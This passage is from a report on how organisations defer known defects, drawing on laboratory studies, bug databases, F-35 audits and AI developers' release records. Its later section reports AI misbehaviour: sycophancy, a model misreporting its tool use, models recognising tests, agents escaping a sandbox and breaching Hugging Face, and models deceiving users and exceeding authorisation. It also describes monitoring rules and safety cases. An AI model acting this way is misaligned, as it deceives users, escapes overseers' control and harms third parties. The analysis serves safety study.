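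- Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, writing in Economics and Business Review (2021), ran the same scenario in Polish with 365 participants, half as many again as Staw's. They found no sign of escalation. People gave more money to the line that was doing better, whoever had chosen it.
- Among the earlier tests they list, one found escalation in simulated management decisions, one found none in marketing decisions, and one found it among German participants but not Chinese ones.
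- *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers published their plans in advance, found partial support for Staw's result.

Białek and his colleagues checked whether participants had divided the money equally out of boredom, but only 40 people had divided it equally. Their sample size gave them a good chance of detecting a fairly small effect. It would be hard to argue that responsibility always causes strong escalation.

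Białek and his colleagues' result is less decisive for release decisions because they left out one step of Staw's experiment, in which the students who had made the first choice were asked to write a short justification. They left it out to test responsibility alone, and because writing a justification could affect memory. Managers who defer a finding often have to write such a justification. If writing it is what commits people to the decision, the acceptance rationale could make a later reversal harder, although its purpose is to open the reasoning to review. Neither experiment can settle this, because neither compared people who made the first choice and wrote a justification with people who made the first choice without writing one.

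Escalation can also fade over time. In another laboratory experiment, 100 business students invested more after a setback but later cut their investment. Having other investments available also restrained them.

### From a scenario to a release meeting

Most participants in these experiments spend a few minutes on an invented problem. They do not lose a job, a customer or a friend if they choose badly, and they cannot ask an engineer to run another test. Real release decisions involve groups of people who know one another, months of documents and formal rules about who must agree.

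High stakes could make people more careful than they are in a scenario, but could also make them more defensive about an earlier decision, so laboratory effects aren't necessarily too large. Research on the sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to continue something because they have already spent money on it, suggests that hypothetical choices can differ from real ones. Białek and his colleagues cite an experiment in which the same participants showed this tendency in written scenarios but the reverse when they had to act on their choices.

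Dillon and Tinsley's manager study included NASA employees and the hurricane work included risk experts, which makes the results more relevant than if all the participants had been students. But those participants were rating a fictional manager or imagining a storm. Most of the near-miss research also comes from one group of collaborators, so independent work such as Kirshner's is especially useful.

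A large difference between people's responses to two versions of a scenario does not show how often the cause operates in practice. The rover experiment can't show what share of deferred findings people accept because they feel safe, and the deaf-effect experiments can't show how many warnings managers ignore. The riskier choice is also not always wrong, since waiting also has disadvantages.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

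The best-supported remedy for complacency after a near miss is to describe the event as a disaster that almost happened. Tinsley and colleagues found that this description encouraged precautions in all three settings they studied. In a flight review, engineers could record what prevented the failure and how close that safeguard came to failing, not only that the vehicle returned. This would take little extra work, because they usually have the measurements already.

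*Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) examined whether messages from an organisation could help people notice near misses. In related laboratory experiments, people were more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success if the organisation emphasised safety or the importance of the project. Each emphasis helped separately. The researchers saw a similar pattern in reports from uncrewed NASA missions. In *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Peter Madsen told BYU News that managers have to back up such talk, because employees notice what managers really value. A message that works in a half-hour laboratory session may lose its effect on staff who see managers always put the schedule first.

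Aiyer and colleagues cite work on outcome bias by Sezer and others, in which people judged decisions more fairly when they first considered the decision-maker's intentions. A review board could similarly grade the acceptance rationale before its members learn how the flight went.

Remedies for the deaf effect focus on the messenger. Keil, Nuijten and Commandeur (2016) proposed that managers are more likely to act on a warning from someone they see as a partner rather than an opponent. This could be a problem for independent safety staff, who are valuable partly because they are willing to oppose a project. An auditor who stays close enough to managers to seem helpful may also begin to share their assumptions.

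An obvious way to prevent escalation is to let someone else make the next decision. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2022 test of this idea by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as having a mixed outcome. If responsibility does not reliably cause escalation, transferring it cannot reliably prevent escalation. A new manager may also inherit the previous manager's files and preferences.

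Participants in several experiments were somewhat more inclined to continue with a failing project when continuing was presented as taking action and stopping as doing nothing. The difference was 0.37 standard deviations, about a third of the gap in ratings of the physician's decision. Launch agendas often present the choice this way, with "launch" as the action and "hold" as doing nothing. They could instead list two actions, launching with the defect or spending a stated number of days on a particular test.

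All these remedies could make teams too cautious. In most of the near-miss experiments, extra precautions count as an improvement, but a team that labels every harmless anomaly a near miss will delay releases and may stop paying attention to the label. A better test would give experienced reviewers a mixture of dangerous and harmless findings and measure whether the remedy helped them tell the two apart.

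## Records and surveys covering many projects

An accident report starts from a failure, so it can't show how many similar decisions turned out well, and organisations that haven't had a disaster rarely let outsiders see their records. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their own cases, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, show how normalization operates but not how often it ends in failure. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them so thoroughly.

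Some records include cases in which nothing went wrong. Software companies keep databases of bugs, auditors count the defects in military aircraft, and researchers have compiled histories of rocket launches and airline incidents. Few of these records were designed to study deferral, so each covers only part of the path from a test finding to its consequences.

### Why failures alone can mislead

Suppose an industry makes 900 releases with a deferred finding and nine of them fail, a failure rate of 1 percent. Investigators examine all nine and discover each time that someone had known about a defect beforehand. Anyone who read only their reports would think deferral was very dangerous, because the reports leave out the 891 releases that succeeded.

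How much deferral added to the risk depends on the other 100 releases, which went ahead with no known defects. If nobody kept records of them, any of these results is possible:

| Failures among the other 100 | Failure rate | Comparison with the 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Releases with deferred findings failed more often |
| 1 | 1% | No difference |
| 3 | 3% | Releases with deferred findings failed less often |

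The last result is less strange than it looks. A release may have no open findings because hardly anyone tested it.

Even if all 100 releases with nothing outstanding succeeded, their true failure rate could still be 1 percent also. At that rate, all 100 would succeed about 37 percent of the time. The chance of an unbroken run of successes falls to 5 percent at about 300 releases, and few industries have that many comparable releases with nothing outstanding.

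The average can also hide a small group of releases with a much higher failure rate. Suppose 50 of the 900 releases had a known defect in a part with no backup, and six of the nine failures were among them. Those 50 would have a failure rate of 12 percent, compared with about 0.35 percent for the other 850. A manager who knew only the 1 percent average would underestimate the risk for the first group and overestimate it for the second.

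NASA and Thiokol managers made a related mistake before Challenger's last launch, when they left the undamaged flights out of their comparison.

### Which bugs get fixed

Microsoft's records cover many findings, most of which never led to an inquiry. In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed*, Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2010) studied bugs in Windows Vista and Windows 7 and surveyed 358 Microsoft employees. Bugs were more likely to be fixed if the person who reported them had a better reputation, or if the people handling them were on the same team and worked near one another.

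The researchers calculated reputation from each person's earlier reports:

*reputation = earlier bugs reported and fixed ÷ (earlier bugs reported + 1)*

Someone who had reported 40 bugs, 30 of which were fixed, would score 30 ÷ 41, or 0.73. Adding 1 to the number of reports keeps a newcomer's score low. A person with one report and one fix scores 0.5, while a person with 100 of each scores 0.99.

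It can be sensible to give more weight to experienced reporters, who probably describe bugs more clearly and pick more important ones. But the measure can't separate good judgment from influence. If developers ignored a tester's early reports for a bad reason, the tester would have a low score, which would correctly predict that developers would ignore the next report too. In the deaf-effect experiments, people's response to a warning also depended partly on who delivered it.

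The effect of distance also has two possible explanations. Colleagues in the same building can easily ask each other questions, whereas a report sent between distant teams may sit unread. Alternatively, a bug may pass between teams because it involves several parts of the system and is harder to fix. The distance between two engineers doesn't affect how much harm the bug does to a customer in either case.

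Guo and colleagues then used the Vista records to predict which Windows 7 bugs Microsoft would fix. Microsoft fixed 68 percent of the bugs they predicted it would, and they correctly predicted 64 percent of all the bugs it fixed. The same influences therefore applied to both releases, but they left many of the decisions unexplained.

Developers sometimes close a bug report without fixing the bug. *Not All Bug Reports Get Fixed*, part of the book *Making Software*, describes a sample of 150,000 reports, 50,000 each from the open-source projects Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. Developers had marked some reports as fixed and others as duplicates, moved elsewhere, not to be fixed, or "works for me", which means they couldn't reproduce the problem. The last label amounts to rejecting the finding, although the error may be real.

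These databases are good evidence of how organisations choose among findings, but they rarely show whether the choices were right, because a report marked "won't fix" usually has no later entry recording how many people the bug hurt.

### Known defects in the F-35

The F-35 fighter has one of the longest public records of deferred findings. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, has delivered every batch with major variance requests, the Pentagon's term for requests to deliver aircraft that don't fully meet the contract. An approved request works as a waiver. In *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 830 different requests. In March 2025, 475 were still open, some after 15 years. Aircraft delivered since 2018 have averaged about 40 each.

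The other 355 requests were closed, but some of the defects may remain. The F-35 programme office closes a request once Lockheed Martin has put the fix into production and started to repair aircraft already delivered, so some of those aircraft may still be awaiting repair. It closes others by accepting the defect unrepaired in return for something else, such as a lower price. GAO did not say how many requests fell into each group.

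Durability tests, which simulate years of flying, revealed many of the defects. Testers found parts that cracked or corroded early, worked loose, or would need replacing before the required 8,000 flight hours. Deferring such a finding can be reasonable. If a part lasts 4,000 hours and the aircraft flies 200 hours a year, the air force has 20 years to replace it, provided that someone tracks the date and the test predicted the wear correctly.

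The programme produced so many of these findings partly because it chose to build aircraft while still developing them. Production began in 2006, and the last phase of the original development programme ended in 2024, after Lockheed Martin had delivered hundreds of aircraft. When a test found a defect, the company often had to correct it on existing aircraft as well as in the design.

Programme officials told GAO that most of the requests were low risk and that every one had a plan for closing it, but they could not produce data to support this. The details were spread across hundreds of documents, and the database meant to combine them did not record the level of risk or how much money and time the fix would take. Officials could look up any single request but had never assessed them all together. Most of the risks may be low, but without a combined assessment neither the officials nor GAO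 can tell whether several of the defects affect the same part or rely on the same inspection.

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), looks at how the F-35 performs with military crews. Its review of fiscal 2025, *F-35 Lightning II*, reported that testers had written 17 new deficiency reports on a single software version, including six in Category I, the most severe. The review did not give a total for all open deficiencies, so readers cannot add its figures to GAO's or use them to tell whether the backlog is shrinking.

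Many of the 17 reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign that the programme had not tested its changes well enough. The programme had planned three rounds of that software and needed at least 13.

In this case, the findings did delay a release. Testers stopped work on the software in February 2024 because of severe deficiencies and poor stability. The programme had planned to send it to front-line units in March 2023 but had still not done so by the end of September 2025.

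Newer F-35s with upgraded computers also had unstable software, but the US military at first refused to accept them. Finished aircraft piled up at Lockheed Martin's sites. In July 2024 the programme agreed to take them with a cut-down version of the software, for training only, and to hold back about $5 million per aircraft until the company met certain conditions. According to GAO, the programme had accepted 174 on these terms by May 2025. At the end of September 2025, DOT&E reported that none of the upgraded aircraft delivered to the US services could yet be used in combat.

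The consequences of waiting probably explain much of the difference. Pilots of older aircraft could keep using the previous software while engineers worked on the next version. The upgraded aircraft had no earlier version to fall back on, and officials thought it too risky to leave more than 100 of them parked together, where one accident could damage many. That concern was reasonable, but the aircraft were accumulating because the programme had continued production before the upgrade was ready.

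The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) describes this as the point at which a programme has demonstrated acceptable performance and reliability. A month earlier, the Pentagon's test office had finished a report on six years of combat testing. Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024) quotes the report's conclusion that the fleet's reliability, maintainability and availability remained "below service expectations". The report also described inaccurate guns and unresolved concerns about defences against hacking.

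*F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, argues that Congress had too little access to the classified report to challenge the decision. POGO has long criticised the aircraft, but the dates support its complaint, since the public could not read even a redacted version until November, eight months after the approval.

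Between fiscal 2021 and 2025, the share of time F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 to 44 percent, and the share they could perform all of them fell from 38 to 25 percent, according to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). Air Force officials blamed part of the 2025 drop on new aircraft waiting for software, but also on corrosion and a shortage of parts, so the figures can't show how much the deferred findings contributed.

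Some failures in use are never recorded. When an F-35's radar or displays become unstable, the pilot may have to restart them in flight. The maintenance system doesn't log these restarts automatically, and DOT&E says pilots have tended not to report them all. Anyone checking whether a known software defect was harmless would therefore have an incomplete count of the failures it had caused.

### Learning from launches and near misses

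Researchers have a fuller record of rocket launches than of work in most industries, because failed launches are hard to hide and every success is also recorded. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used that record to examine how an organisation's past successes and failures were related to its later results. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. How much they learned also depended on the size of the failure and how much experience they already had.

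If organisations learn relatively little from successes, a long run of them is a weak reason to think that engineers understand a known defect. That would weaken the common argument that the defect is acceptable because the system has worked so far. A shuttle that came home with burned seals, for example, counts as a success if the record covers only whether the launch worked.

After a failure, an organisation usually stops to investigate, redesigns parts and gets money for repairs. These steps may account for much of the improvement, so the study doesn't show that organisations should fail more often. An organisation could take some of the same steps after an alarming test, without losing a rocket.

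Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley looked for this kind of learning in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). They used data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between airlines, such as their routes, could not produce the result. They found that airlines became safer after their own accidents and other airlines' accidents. Airlines also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear sign of serious danger.

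The pattern matches the laboratory experiments by Dillon and Tinsley, in which people took more care if they saw an event as a disaster that almost happened. Here, large organisations were making real decisions with high stakes. The support is not fully independent, since two of the three researchers also ran the experiments. Studies of this kind may also overstate how much airlines learn from near misses, because an airline that starts to take safety more seriously may report more near misses and have fewer accidents even if it learns nothing from them.

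The test findings that organisations most often carry from one release to the next are those that cause a little damage and no alarm. Discouragingly, these findings resemble the quiet near misses from which the airlines did not learn.

### Thirty-three studies of normalization

Nejc Sedlar, Amy Irwin and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed 33 studies of the normalization of deviance, covering oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of this size and range as consistent evidence that the same dynamics occur in every sector. They infer that these dynamics occur in any organisation that manages risk under competitive pressure.

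The review is strong evidence that Vaughan's account applies beyond NASA, but it doesn't show how common normalization is. Researchers who study normalization usually choose a workplace where they expect to find it, and studies that don't find it are less likely to be published. The thirty-three studies can therefore agree with one another even if normalization doesn't occur in most workplaces.

If Barkett and colleagues are right that limits move wherever organisations manage risk under competition, this happens in safe organisations too. To find out when it leads to accidents, researchers would need to compare how far the limits moved in each project with how often that project failed.

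### What staff said about pressure

Pressure rarely appears in records of decisions, so researchers and investigators have to ask people about it. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its employees who represented the FAA in certification work. According to the House committee's report on the 737 MAX, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

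This survey is more valuable than most testimony because respondents answered it while Boeing was still certifying the MAX, before either crash. They could not have been reinterpreting ordinary arguments with managers in light of the 346 deaths. Boeing also had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

The percentages describe only the people who answered. Suppose half of a workforce replies to a survey and 39 percent of those who reply report pressure. If none of the others felt any, the true share is about 20 percent, and if all of them did, it is about 70 percent. People who fear reprisals may stay silent, while people with a grievance may be especially keen to reply, so it isn't clear whether the survey figure is too high or too low.

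In a safety-culture survey published in 2020, the FAA asked staff in its aviation safety organisation about their leaders and working conditions. According to the House committee's report, many employees thought senior leaders were too concerned with the aviation industry's business goals and were not held accountable for safety decisions. Staff replied after both crashes and months of criticism of the agency, so hindsight may have influenced their answers. The answers still matter because some came from people who were supposed to check the manufacturers' work.

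Self-reports are good evidence of what people felt and whether they thought it was safe to speak, but they can't establish that a manager's pressure changed a particular decision. An engineer may feel pressured and still refuse to sign, while another may approve a weak design without noticing any pressure, as one would expect from Vaughan's account of NASA's culture of production. Neither survey counted how many findings Boeing or the FAA had deferred.

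### Comparison with the accident reports

The wider records support the accident investigators on several points. Boeing staff described pressure before there was a crash to explain. At Microsoft, where no disaster was involved, a report's chance of being acted on depended partly on who wrote it and where they worked. F-35 officials, like TSB's directors, could not state the combined risk of their open defects, so this weakness also occurs in projects that did not collapse.

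Accident reports and the F-35 records differ on what usually happens after a finding is deferred. In an accident report, a deferred finding leads to deaths or ruin. In the F-35 records, hundreds of known defects have stayed open for years, and the auditors and testers mostly describe aircraft that are late, expensive or unable to fly their missions. These problems are serious, but they build up slowly, which gives the programme time to change course. An organisation that based its view of deferral only on Challenger would probably stop too many releases.

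The studies of launches and airlines also found that organisations generally improved after failures, whereas a reader of the Challenger and Columbia reports could conclude that NASA had learned almost nothing between the two accidents. Both can be true, because NASA did repair the part that had failed on Challenger, and Columbia was lost to a different fault.

None of these sources traces individual findings from the test, through the decision to defer them, to any harm they caused. Some organisations already hold most of the data needed to do this. A software company, for example, could match the bugs open at release against users' later crash reports and compare the results for bugs its reviewers had called minor and serious.

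## What AI developers report about their own release decisions

AI developers hold many of the records needed to study their release decisions, including test results, testers' comments and logs of how people use each model. Outsiders mostly see what developers choose to publish. At major launches, developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested the model. They may also publish a post-mortem after a failure, and their policies set out what they promise to do in future.

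A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing fact, such as that its staff had doubts before a launch, but more reason to make those doubts sound vague. Its admission that staff had doubts therefore deserves more trust than its description of them. Companies also tend to write post-mortems only about failures the public noticed, so readers can't tell from published accounts how often developers overrule their testers without bad results.

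### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI later judged that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

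OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. But none of the checks that could block the launch was yet designed to catch sycophancy.

Only the OpenAI staff who tried the update by hand had noticed anything wrong, and some of them were mainly concerned about its tone and style. Managers gave more weight to the favourable user trial.

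The user trial was a poor way to settle the testers' doubts. It measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model can do well on all three. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' ratings, so the training and the trial were likely to miss the same faults. Perkin-Elmer made a similar mistake with Hubble's mirror when it trusted the instrument that had guided the polishing over two others that gave different results.

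OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April. It recognised the problem on Sunday and late that day changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This reduced the worst effects until the rollback began on Monday 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure could affect many of them. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

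OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality issues block a launch. The company said it would act on testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even if the user trial looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to consider letting volunteers try some models early, and to publish known limitations with each update.

This pledge moves some of the burden of proof to those who want to launch, but it sets no minimum for how many testers must object or how strongly. A manager could honour it by discussing a tester's unease and then deciding it was too slight to matter.

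Users could confirm that the model flattered them and that OpenAI withdrew it, but they couldn't see the testers' notes or the trial results. OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. That claim makes the launch look more forgivable, and only OpenAI's own records could confirm it.

### Simulating a release

OpenAI's researchers have since tried to forecast how a model will behave in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that reuses old conversations:

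1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
5. Use another AI model to count how often each known kind occurs, and treat that rate as the forecast.
6. If the company releases the model, measure the same rates in real use and compare them with the forecast.

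The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and finalised the forecasts before looking at the results from real use. However, the forecasts relied on an improvement the researchers made to the method after the model's release.

In 13 cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12, or 92 percent. A standard kind of test, which uses prompts that have provoked bad behaviour in the past, was right in 7, about as good as guessing.

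Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common in GPT-5.4 as in the model before it. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds. It did better in cases where the rate had changed substantially, coming closer in 8 of the 11, but reviewers deciding on a release don't yet know which rates will change.

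The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. On a service that produces 100 million replies a day, reviewers would have expected about 1,700 daily cases and got about 35,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real settings, which engineers may be able to remove.

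The method reduces one serious weakness of traditional tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classed at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations and 5.4 percent of the real ones.

Simulation is harder when a model also edits files or uses other software, because an unreleased model could do real damage during the test. The researchers therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses. When it had access to the original conversation, the code and records of earlier responses, an AI judge mistook its imitations for real responses 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart.

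Simulations still cannot reliably forecast rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10 percent chance of containing one. The forecasts are therefore most useful for common misbehaviour that does limited harm each time, which is also the kind that a developer can most reasonably put off fixing.

The simulation might have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy before the update's launch, since it would have shown the update replying to ordinary users, but someone would still have had to recognise flattery as a fault. The researchers say their search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, but they concluded this afterwards and from a single example.

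Outsiders can make a rougher version of the same forecast. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. An independent group with access to a new model could therefore look for large discrepancies in a developer's published forecasts, but not small ones.

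### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. The models were working as agents, able to use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, its staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

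| Date in 2026 | Who saw a signal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted responders, who traced the activity to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server | OpenAI took the server offline and, over two days, closed the gaps it had found |
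| 7 July | | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the breach of 11–13 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began containment |

This was a deferral during testing, before any public release, and one of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. But on 27 June, people who could have recommended stopping the evaluation knew of unexpected activity and let the run continue. The May warning is closer to a failure of communication. Even in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know how significant the agents' behaviour was.

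An evaluation of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the June alert may have seemed less alarming than it would have in another setting. Nobody had to show that the run was safe to continue. Pausing an internal test for a few days would have been far less disruptive than postponing a product launch, which makes the decision to continue harder to defend.

The resumption on 7 July came after OpenAI had blocked the weak points it knew about and reported the flaw to the company that made the server software. The next day, agents began to exploit a different flaw, which nobody had known about. The models were still inclined to look for ways around their restrictions, and some had been trained while the earlier gaps were open. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company's training had sometimes rewarded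 this kind of behaviour, an effect that repairing the server could not reverse.

OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* made the stronger claim that the company knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. One team knew, but that doesn't mean anyone with authority over all the tests did. The record is too short to tell whether this was normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense.

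Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis on the same day as OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. But Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore began on the day that testing resumed and did not cover the decisions of May and June, for which OpenAI's account is the only public one.

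Governments may learn more, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and 15 states have told it to preserve documents. The Next Web noted that European law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. That duty may not cover the unreleased model behind most of the intrusion.

### Findings that changed a decision

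Other findings have led developers to hold a model back or change it. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 after finding that it deceived people strategically at a high rate. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version, which it considered much improved. Readers know about Apollo's advice only because Anthropic published it in the model's system card in May 2025. Anthropic relied largely on its own judgment that further training had dealt with the problem.

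In 2026 OpenAI stopped its staff from using a new model designed to work for long periods, because the model had taken unauthorised actions. The company turned those incidents into new tests and found that a model that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. Releasing the original model only to employees had exposed problems that earlier tests missed, while OpenAI could still easily withdraw it.

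OpenAI restricted use of GPT-6 Astra. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities that could cause severe harm, including hacking. In August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking, and in September it confirmed that it had. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a model at that level can find new weaknesses in secure systems and develop attacks on them without step-by-step human help. OpenAI released Astra in September, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full abilities.

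This restriction works against people who would misuse the model. It may do less about attacks that nobody requested, because refusing dangerous requests can't prevent those by itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that in simulations Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it trusts. The institute had switched off OpenAI's hacking safeguards, so its result doesn't show how often the public version would do this.

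On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, did not always tell users accurately what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without asking them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

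The model had improved at persisting when a task became hard. Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits. A review based only on how many tasks the model completed might have supported release, just as the user trial supported the GPT-4o update.

The decision to pull Astra 6.1 fits OpenAI's 2025 pledge to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, but other things had changed too. This time the evidence was a measured decline from the previous model rather than a few testers' impressions. Waiting would also do relatively little harm, since users already had a strong model in GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base. The company was also under investigation and had just paused the training of its most capable models. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reports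 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The Hugging Face incident happened before that bar applied.

### Promises to pause

AI developers began publishing policies specifying in advance which findings should make them stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early policies set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. These commitments are meant to bind a company before production pressure builds up.

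In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It would instead publish plans for improving safety and reports on the risks of its models.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The argument for the change is that one company's pause may not make anyone safer, because if its rivals continue, the most careful developer falls behind and loses influence over how others build AI. But managers are also most tempted to accept a weak argument for proceeding when the race is close, and the new policy removes the obligation to stop in that situation.

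The next voluntary pauses came from OpenAI. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the Hugging Face breach and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as the reasons for slowing down in August. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

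OpenAI also changed what happens after an alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new rule. If monitoring suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, before this change, responders had confirmed that the activity was real and still let the evaluation run. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

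On 20 September, with the new arrangements in place, an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reported that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. This was much faster than in the summer, when it took weeks, but much longer than the half-hour the August rule allows for ruling out a false alarm. OpenAI then suspended all training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools.

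### Safety cases

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a stricter rule requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has to cover the whole system, including how its defects might combine, while an acceptance rationale justifies proceeding with one known defect.

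OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each more capable model may behave in ways that nobody expected. Its guidelines ask for:

- checks of the training tasks, so that models don't earn rewards for cheating
- measurements of whether models recognise tests, with limits that would block further training
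- attempts to break the isolation of the training environment before a model does
- records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter afterwards
- written dissents, and approval by senior leaders including the head of safety

Recording dissent before a decision would help later investigators see what the objectors knew at the time, without relying on testimony given after a failure. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, however, that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not the use of a model by employees or the public.

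The blogger thezvi welcomed the proposal but doubted that completing every item would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. A list can cover only the dangers its writers have thought of. He also wanted developers to count an attempted breach as an incident even if their defences stopped it, which would turn more near misses into recorded findings.

By November, OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It acknowledged that the requirements slow its releases.

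David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned and wrote in the Atlantic in October that the company was not taking enough care as it moved "from one launch to the next". CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports his objection to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. OpenAI replied that it does pause training and hold models back when it needs to. Robinson knew the launch process well, but his published criticism is of its general pace and culture and doesn't establish that any particular decision was wrong.

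### Letting outsiders in

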